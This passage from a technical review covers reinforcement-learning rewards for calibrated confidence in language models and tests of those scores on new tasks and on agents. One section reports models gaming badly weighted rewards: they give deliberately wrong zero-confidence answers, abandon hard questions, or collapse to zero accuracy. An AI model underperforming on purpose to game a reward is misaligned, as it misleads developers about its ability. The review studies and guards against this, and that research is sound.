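$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last form shows both incentives. Any gap between $q$ and $p$ lowers the reward, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model is also rewarded for giving better answers.

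| True chance of being right | States the true chance | States 50% | States 100% | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

However, RLCR rewards improvement more on questions the model is already likely to get right. If the model's stated confidence matches its chance of success, raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under RLVR, either improvement adds 0.10. RLCR may therefore give a model less incentive to improve on its hardest questions, although answering as well as it can still maximizes its expected reward.

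### Results on the training task

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the pretrained model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer usually requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Both necessary paragraphs were included in a third of the examples, one was missing in another third, and both were missing in the rest, so there was good reason to doubt many of the answers. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, and a response counted as correct only if its answer matched the reference exactly.

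The responses had four parts: reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level. One question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The RLVR model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also named the wrong person, but noted that the name wasn't well known in the field and gave 25% confidence.

The tests on HotpotQA itself used questions with both paragraphs present. The right-hand columns average six other datasets.

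| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
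| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by at most about one percentage point, which is within the three-point margin of error, and its calibration was far better than RLVR's. The RLVR model's ECE is exactly what it would be if the model had stated 100% confidence in every answer, and it nearly always stated 90% or more. RLVR is a weak baseline for calibration because its training never involved stating a confidence. The researchers simply added a sentence asking for one at the end.

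The probability that the RLVR model assigned to its own answer tokens was slightly better than RLCR's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69. Damani and colleagues describe this signal as performing poorly, which is true of its calibration but not of how well it ranks answers. RLCR's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, only modestly better than the score of about 0.235 it would have received by always stating the average accuracy.

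The abstention reward in the table gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.5 and doubling turns these into 1, 0 and −1, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring with $t=0.5$. The model trained with this reward did better than the RLVR model but much worse than the RLCR model. However, the test prompt required it to give a percentage and never abstain, which it hadn't learned to do.

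Most of the gain comes from the reward, and a small part comes from the written analysis. When the team told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's 0.37. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also cut RLCR's average response from 249 tokens to 113, compared with 92 for RLVR, so an operator who cares about cost could reasonably leave it out.

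The results were weaker with a newer model. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, against 0.36 after RLVR, and an AUROC of only 0.58. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from another developer, had a lower ECE of 0.09 but the same AUROC. RLCR improved on RLVR for both models, but their confidence scores still didn't separate right HotpotQA answers from wrong ones very well.

### Results on other tasks

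The averages don't show how widely results differ across the six other datasets. The next table orders the datasets by how many answers the RLCR model got right. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

| Dataset | Accuracy, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RLVR |
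|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

RLCR was well calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. On CommonsenseQA, where 91% of its answers were right, most of its 30-point calibration gap must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, most of the gap must be overconfidence. The model seems to have kept giving middling percentages without adjusting them enough for a much easier or much harder test. Damani and colleagues point out that RLVR did well on CommonsenseQA only because the test was easy.

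The AUROCs are more encouraging, at between 0.72 and 0.74 on four of the six datasets, even though the training questions were quite different. RLCR was also more accurate than RLVR on average, but nearly all of the difference came from the two mathematics tests. On MATH-500, RLVR training lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 38.6%, and RLCR mostly avoided this loss.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated confidences were consistent with one another. If a question has one right answer, its confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On other tasks they often exceeded 1, though by less than the RLVR model's did. Even so, when the team sampled several responses per question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than with a plain majority vote.

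Results were less favourable after training on mathematics, which used 15,000 problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection. On three mathematics tests, RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.67. The RLCR model's analyses tended to be vague. In one problem about friends watching films, the model failed to subtract some films that several of them had seen together, so it answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis cited the wording of the question as the problem and gave a confidence of 60%.

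To get better analyses, the team first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This raised the AUROC to 0.78. It also cut accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

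### How a model can game the reward

The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model that always answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues trained an RLVR model further on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

Adding a reward for correctness fixes this only if the balance is right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, looked at what happens when the Brier penalty counts double. An honest model with a probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

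$$p-2p(1-p)=2p^2-p$$

If the model has a 30% chance of being right ($p=0.3$), its expected reward for trying is −0.12. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With the log score instead of the Brier score, that threshold is about 65%.

Writing "Unknown" is a way of abstaining, but here the developer never chose the threshold, and a model that stops attempting hard questions during training can't learn to solve them. The problem may also be hard to notice, because overall accuracy can still go up if the model is getting better at easy questions.

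Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. These are some of the accuracies:

| Reward | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, easy | medium | hard | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
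| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty on HotpotQA, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if it were giving up selectively. On DeepMath, another set of mathematics problems, it gave up completely. Yet the same reward did almost no damage on Big-Math, although the model got only about a third of the hard problems right. Evidently, a model doesn't always learn to cheat in training, even when the reward gives it an incentive to.

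Damani and colleagues had seen the same inconsistency. On an artificial task of predicting the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, the log version of their reward led the model to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log version kept an accuracy of 59.5%. They suspected that both the data and the model's size matter. Tan and colleagues' results fit that, since their model had 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, but neither study isolates the cause.

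### Rewards that can't be gamed this way

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. For smooth functions, the reward is safe over the whole range of confidence if it meets three conditions:

1. Honesty has to be the best policy. This requires $c f'(c)+(1-c)g'(c)=0$ at every $c$, so that a small change from the true probability gains nothing on average.
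2. As confidence rises, the reward for a correct answer must never fall, and the reward for a wrong answer must never rise.
3. At a confidence close to 0, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

The double penalty breaks the third condition, because at zero confidence it gives a correct answer −1 and a wrong answer 0. RLCR gives both answers 0, which just satisfies the condition.

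It may seem odd that checking one end of the scale is sufficient. The average reward of an honest model is $E(p)=pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$, and by the first condition its derivative is simply

$$E'(p)=f(p)-g(p)$$

A higher chance of being right therefore increases the expected reward as long as correct answers receive more reward than wrong ones at that level of confidence. By the second condition, this difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so if it isn't negative at the lowest confidence, it isn't negative at any higher level.

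RLVR's reward also meets these conditions, but only because it doesn't depend on confidence, so a model gets the same reward whether it states the honest percentage, 100%, or any other number. For the honest percentage to be strictly better than any other, $f$ must strictly increase with confidence and $g$ must strictly decrease.

The log score fails because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. The log score becomes safe if the developer gives it less weight and keeps confidence away from the extremes. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19, which is safe when confidence stays above roughly 0.5%. Accuracy stayed close to that achieved by training with the correctness-only reward.

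Kalai and colleagues' scoring leads to the same family of rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging it over any mixture of thresholds gives a reward that can't be gamed, provided the average is finite. The Behavioral Alignment Score, which counts all thresholds equally, is one such reward. If low thresholds count for more, with weight $2(1-t)$, the result is exactly the RLCR reward:

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2,\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-c^2$$

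RLCR therefore trains a model for users who mostly tolerate errors, since the average threshold under this weighting is one third.

### Leaning towards caution or confidence

All of these rewards are highest on average when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, but they differ in how much they penalize slight overconfidence and underconfidence. This matters because no trained model is perfectly calibrated. The table shows how much average reward the model loses by claiming 90% or 50% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

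| Reward | Loss from claiming 90% | Loss from claiming 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Behavioral Alignment Score | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Tan and colleagues designed a series of rewards, including Overconfidence-4, to penalize overconfidence less heavily. The Behavioral Alignment Score, which they call the Brier-log hybrid when they use it as a reward, penalizes overconfidence almost three times as heavily as underconfidence. This score seems the better choice for medical advice, where false certainty does more harm than needless doubt.

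The trained models mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was most overconfident when the reward counted only correctness, and it became less overconfident as the rewards penalized claims of high confidence more heavily. Tests with Qwen3-4B and a small Gemma 4 model showed similar trends. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

Tan and colleagues say that accuracy was largely similar under the safe rewards and the correctness-only reward. This is true for most of the safe rewards, but the Brier-log hybrid is a clear exception on DeepMath, where accuracy fell from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy problems and from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard ones. A safe reward removes one reason for a model to get worse, but it doesn't ensure that training goes well.

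### Confidence in the reasoning, and in several answers

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and RLCR then teaches it to be confident all the same. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers: its confidence $c_a$ in the answer and its confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

$$\Omega=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

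The two numbers should agree when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning should be low when the answer is wrong. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, so the model learns about its quality only from whether the final answer is right.

Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math. They then tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six sets of other questions.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
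|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 59.5% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
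| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.80 | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

In these independent runs, RLCR again improved calibration a great deal, but it reduced accuracy more than in the original study. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 0.6 points for Qwen3, 2.0 for Qwen2.5 and 7.4 for Llama. RL-ARC recovered some of this loss and had a lower ECE in every row. It also beat behavioural calibration, a method based on Kalai and colleagues' scoring that other researchers have used to train 4-billion-parameter models.

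Most of RL-ARC's advantage over RLCR is in the percentages. On non-mathematical questions, the AUROC of two of the three models didn't change at all. The formula suggests a reason. If both weights equal $\lambda$, the average reward is highest at

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

which is always a little below $p$. With $\lambda=1$ and an even chance of being right, the best claim is 40%. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the answer's confidence, and it favours understatement. For models that are too sure of themselves, that alone could lower the ECE without any better knowledge of which answers are wrong. Deliberate errors still don't pay, because the highest possible reward rises with $p$.

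But an experiment that removed one penalty at a time doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Qwen2.5 had its best ECE on other tasks, 0.15, when only the penalty on wrong answers was used. In theory, the model could avoid that penalty completely by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning. Perhaps the two numbers are so closely linked in the model that lowering one also lowers the other.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by training the model to give several answers, with a confidence for each. This suits questions such as medical diagnosis, where a doctor wants a list of possibilities. Given a description of a patient, Qwen3-8B trained this way named an average of 0.77 correct conditions in a list of three, using 510 tokens. The ordinary RLCR model, sampled three times, averaged 0.65 and used 1,378 tokens. However, the first diagnosis on the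 list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the ordinary model.

### When supervised training is enough

Reinforcement learning and supervised training can use the same labels, which raises the question of whether reinforcement learning is worth the extra trouble. Damani and colleagues' study allows a direct comparison. They trained a separate classifier on the RLVR model's marked answers, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model as RLCR.

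The classifier and RLCR had similar Brier scores on the training task, HotpotQA, at 0.22 and 0.21. On mathematics, the classifier was clearly better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR did better on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58 after training on HotpotQA, and 0.60 against 0.55 after training on mathematics. Lee and Lee found a similar pattern with a separate estimator, which matched or beat RL-ARC's AUROC on mathematics and did worse elsewhere.

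Each of these classifiers learned from a single kind of question. Training on a wider mixture, like the 16 datasets in the earlier work on teaching models what they don't know, might have helped them on new tasks. These studies also don't show that supervised training needs a second model, since Xie and colleagues got good results from a single set of weights.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR generalizes better: the model reasons about its doubts, its accuracy keeps changing during training so it has to keep adjusting its confidence, and it uses the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. Another experiment gives some support to training a model to solve and judge at the same time. The researchers trained a finished RLVR model further, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not to the answer. Accuracy stayed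 at 62.0%, but the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, lower than for both RLCR and the classifier.

The classifier requires a second large model, both in training and in use. RLCR needs only one model, but its full responses to HotpotQA questions are 2.7 times as long as RLVR's. The written analysis adds 136 tokens, and generating them takes far more compute than the single pass needed for a yes/no grade.

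For some tasks, reinforcement learning has no advantage at all. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a system for a public legal office that sends court documents to the right department. The model chooses from a fixed list and gives a probability $p_a$ to every option $a$. One way to train it is to sample an option and reward it with $z_a-p_a$, where $z_a$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. On average, the resulting update is

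$$\sum_a p_a(z_a-p_a)\nabla\log p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-z_a)^2$$

This is half the update that minimising the Brier score directly would give. If the right option is known, the direct method reaches the same optimum without the random variation from sampling. Antunes and colleagues therefore chose supervised training with proper scoring rules.

Their argument doesn't extend to a whole reasoning model. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, but nobody has listed every chain of reasoning that leads to it, so the model has to try some and learn from the results. The argument does apply to the confidence attached to a finished answer, because a supervised loss can use the answer's mark directly. Reinforcement learning is also the natural choice when only the consequences of the chosen action are known. If the office sends a document to the wrong department, it learns that the choice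 was wrong but not which department was right.

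## Testing the score on new tasks and on the model's own mistakes

A confidence score that works well on questions similar to those in its training data can still fail in use. The questions may cover a new subject, the model may make the same mistake every time, or the task may take dozens of steps. Researchers have tested scores under each of these conditions, and an operator can repeat several of the tests with a few hundred labelled answers.

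### New subject matter

Since the first studies, trained scores have been less reliable on new subjects. P(IK) trained on trivia did poorly on mathematics, and RLCR's percentages stayed too close to the middle on tests much easier or harder than its training data.

Gulati and Wunder measured the loss for their activation probe. They trained it on GSM8K or on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and tested it on both. These are the AUROCs:

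| Model | Tested on | Yes/no score, untrained | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on the other dataset | Surface features, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.738 |
| | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 |
| | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.692 |
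| | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.771 |

The probe did between 4 and 27 percentage points worse when it was tested on a different dataset. It beat the yes/no score in five of six cases on familiar questions, but did worse than the yes/no score in five of six after the switch. An operator who had tested only on familiar questions would usually have picked the score that did worse on new ones.

However, the team also ran the models at lower numerical precision on MATH and allowed longer responses, so we can't tell from the results how much of the loss came from the new problems. Both datasets consist of mathematics, and a switch from mathematics to law might cause a larger loss.

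The last column comes from a classifier that uses only seven surface features of a solution, such as the number of words, lines and digits. After training on GSM8K, it did better on MATH than the transferred probe for two of the three models. When the team removed everything in the activations that these features could predict, transfer to MATH got worse, and Llama's AUROC fell to 0.448, so having learned the features does not fully explain the probe's problem. Transfer may have worsened because length and layout relate to the activations differently in the two datasets, so a correction learned on GSM8K adds errors on MATH.

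Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, got better results by training the whole model. They trained search agents, which can query a search engine several times before answering, on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ), the source of NQ-Open. They then tested the agents on a new dataset, SimpleQA-verified, which has 1,000 carefully checked factual questions. In each cell below, the first figure is for an agent rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, and the second is for one also rewarded for accurate confidence.

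| Model | ECE, training datasets | ECE, new dataset | AUROC, training datasets | AUROC, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.19 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.28 | 0.44 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.64 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.93 |

The trained agents ranked their answers better on the new dataset than on the ones they trained on, but so did the ordinary agents. The gain from confidence training is therefore a fairer measure of how well the training transferred. It averaged about 9 points of AUROC on the training datasets and 6 on the new one, so most of the benefit carried over, although the agents were still answering short factual questions with the same copy of Wikipedia.

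The most reliable safeguard is to label some answers from the new task and measure the score again. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect Llama's collapse on MATH, but not Qwen's 4-point loss on GSM8K. If no labels are available, Gulati and Wunder recommend using the yes/no score.

### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

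A model that doesn't know a fact may also lack the knowledge to notice that its answer is wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a set of 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. Out of every 100 answers, it approved about 74 right ones and 17 wrong ones. An approved answer therefore had about an 82% chance of being right, only slightly better than the 75.5% for unchecked answers. Its rejections were more informative, because about five in six rejected answers were wrong.

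Sampling more answers doesn't necessarily help, since a model can repeat a false belief every time. Hamidieh and colleagues address this by comparing the model with others. They convert answers to embeddings and measure how similar they are in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. If $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity among the model's own answers, and $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$ is their average similarity to the other models' answers, then

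$$U_{\text{self}} = 1-\bar{s}_{\text{own}}, \qquad U_{\text{between}} = \bar{s}_{\text{own}}-\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$$

The total uncertainty is the sum of the two, which equals $1-\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$. Suppose a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its answers are identical, so $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0 and any method based on repetition treats the answer as certain. If the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers is 0.4, the total uncertainty is $1-0.4=0.6$.

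The team tested this with five models from different developers. They compared taking two answers from each model with taking ten from a single model, so both methods generated ten answers. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. Disagreement between models was most useful among the 5% of answers with the lowest $U_{\text{self}}$, where it was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

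The effect on accuracy was smaller. When the system withheld the least certain fifth of answers, switching from the single-model score to total uncertainty raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 66.2% to 69.2% and on TriviaQA from 69.0% to 70.2%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the switch lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Comparing models' answers works best when a question has one right answer that most of the models know. The models that get it right then agree, while the others tend to give different wrong answers. The comparison works less well for summaries, because two good summaries can differ a lot. It can also fail when models trained on similar text make the same error, which may partly explain the weak result on TruthfulQA.

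More capable models benefited too, though the ones tested are no longer current. On SimpleQA, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method needs only text, so it works on commercial models, but the operator has to run or pay for several models. For some tasks, one other model may be enough. On TriviaQA, comparing Mistral-7B with one other model improved error detection, even when that model was less than half its size.

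### Who wrote the mistake

A model might also approve a wrong answer because the answer is its own. Gulati and Wunder list self-preference among the known biases of models that act as judges, citing *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). This bias is hard to test for because a model's own mistakes are usually more plausible than those from other sources. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma wrong answers from another source, it rejected them more readily than its own, but it also rejected absurd answers more readily than plausible ones.

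Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of authorship separately from that of plausibility by keeping the mistake identical and changing only its stated source. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In one version, the false step appeared only in the reasoning. In the others, the prompt also repeated it as a message from the user, as the output of a tool, or as an entry in a memory block supplied by the system.

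The table shows how often a selection of the models explicitly identified the step as wrong, with 30 tasks in each row.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User message | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 93% |
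| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, mathematics | 53% | 50% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, mathematics | 77% | 93% | 93% |

The best label raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 9 remained significant.

Repeating the false step could have helped just by drawing attention to it, so the team ran further tests on Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. Putting it in plain brackets, with no indication of who wrote it, raised the rate from 17% to 33%. A neutral tag raised it to 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. So a little under half of the effect came from separating the step from the surrounding text, and the rest came from the label. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help.

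With only 30 tasks, a rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 83%, so the study provides good evidence that labels matter but doesn't establish which label works best. The result also depends on how the request is worded. When the request asked the model to point out any wrong value by name, which was one of five phrasings, the memory label added only 7 points.

The study provides limited evidence about self-evaluation because the researchers wrote the false steps instead of using the models' own mistakes, and because they measured whether the model named the error, not how confident it would be in its final answer. Reasoning models also had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 identified every false step under every label, although the team ran only 57 trials with it.

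Self-preference may matter less for other kinds of overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that models systematically overestimate their success at multi-step tasks, and concluded that self-preference doesn't explain why.

An easy precaution is to have the model grade a finished answer in a separate message, presented as text from someone else. But how the text is labeled can also make a model too trusting. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from a memory block 3% of the time by default, and 70% of the time when prompted to treat the memory as true.

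### What the model knows that an outsider doesn't

If a model has special access to its own reliability, its internal signals should contain information that no outside judge could get from the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such signals at the line break right after the answer. There, the model has processed the question and answer but not the request to check them, so any assessment found there formed before the request.

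A probe on these activations predicted Gemma's later yes/no verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the correctness of the answer reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715. Gemma's activations therefore contained much more information about its verdict than its stated confidence did.

The model also seems to use this information. When the team replaced the answer's tokens with average values, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer recovered about three quarters of that ability. Removing the signal only at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

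However, this probe predicts what Gemma will say about an answer, which is often different from whether the answer is right. Suppose a probe could predict the verdicts perfectly. It would give a high score to 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so its AUROC for correctness would be only

$$\frac{0.98+(1-0.68)}{2}=0.65$$

Gulati and Wunder warn of the same problem with their own probe, even though they trained it on correct and incorrect answers. A model's belief about an answer usually agrees with the facts, so a probe can do well in training by tracking either the belief or the facts. The difference matters most when the model is confident but wrong, because a probe that tracks belief would rate the wrong answer as correct.

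An operator can check for this by testing the probe only on answers the model has approved. If the probe can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, it adds little to the model's own verdict. Gulati and Wunder didn't test their probe on cases where belief and truth conflict, so they claim only that it predicts errors.

Earlier evidence suggests that any special access a model has to its own knowledge is limited. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, Mistral graded Llama's answers better than Llama did. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) reflected a model's particular gaps only slightly. Both studies used models much older than today's. A proper test would be to train an outside model and an internal probe on the same labelled answers, then compare them on new questions. Until someone has run that test on the model in question, an operator has little reason to insist that the model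 grade itself when a better judge is available.

### Long tasks with tools

An agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied the confidence of models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in this setting.

In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark before trying them. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models gave more accurate estimates, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

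A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row, which it could accept or decline. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average and perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon cut its acceptance rate to about half and began to make a profit, but GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious but no better at telling which jobs it could do.

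The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent has to fix problems in real software projects. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could use up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten model configurations ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first step.

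The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking. It also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, which eventually undid the improvement. Several of these models recovered when asked to reflect on the submitted solution, so asking for a fresh assessment at the end may be better than relying on an estimate from the middle of the work. Models trained to reason were no better than the others.

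Xuan and colleagues asked whether the type of tool matters. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools it could use when prompted, and after reinforcement learning with the tools. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Tool | Dataset | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | NQ | 88% | 90% | 95% |
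| | HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code interpreter | AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| | MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. The researchers suggest this is because a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas faulty code often produces an error message.

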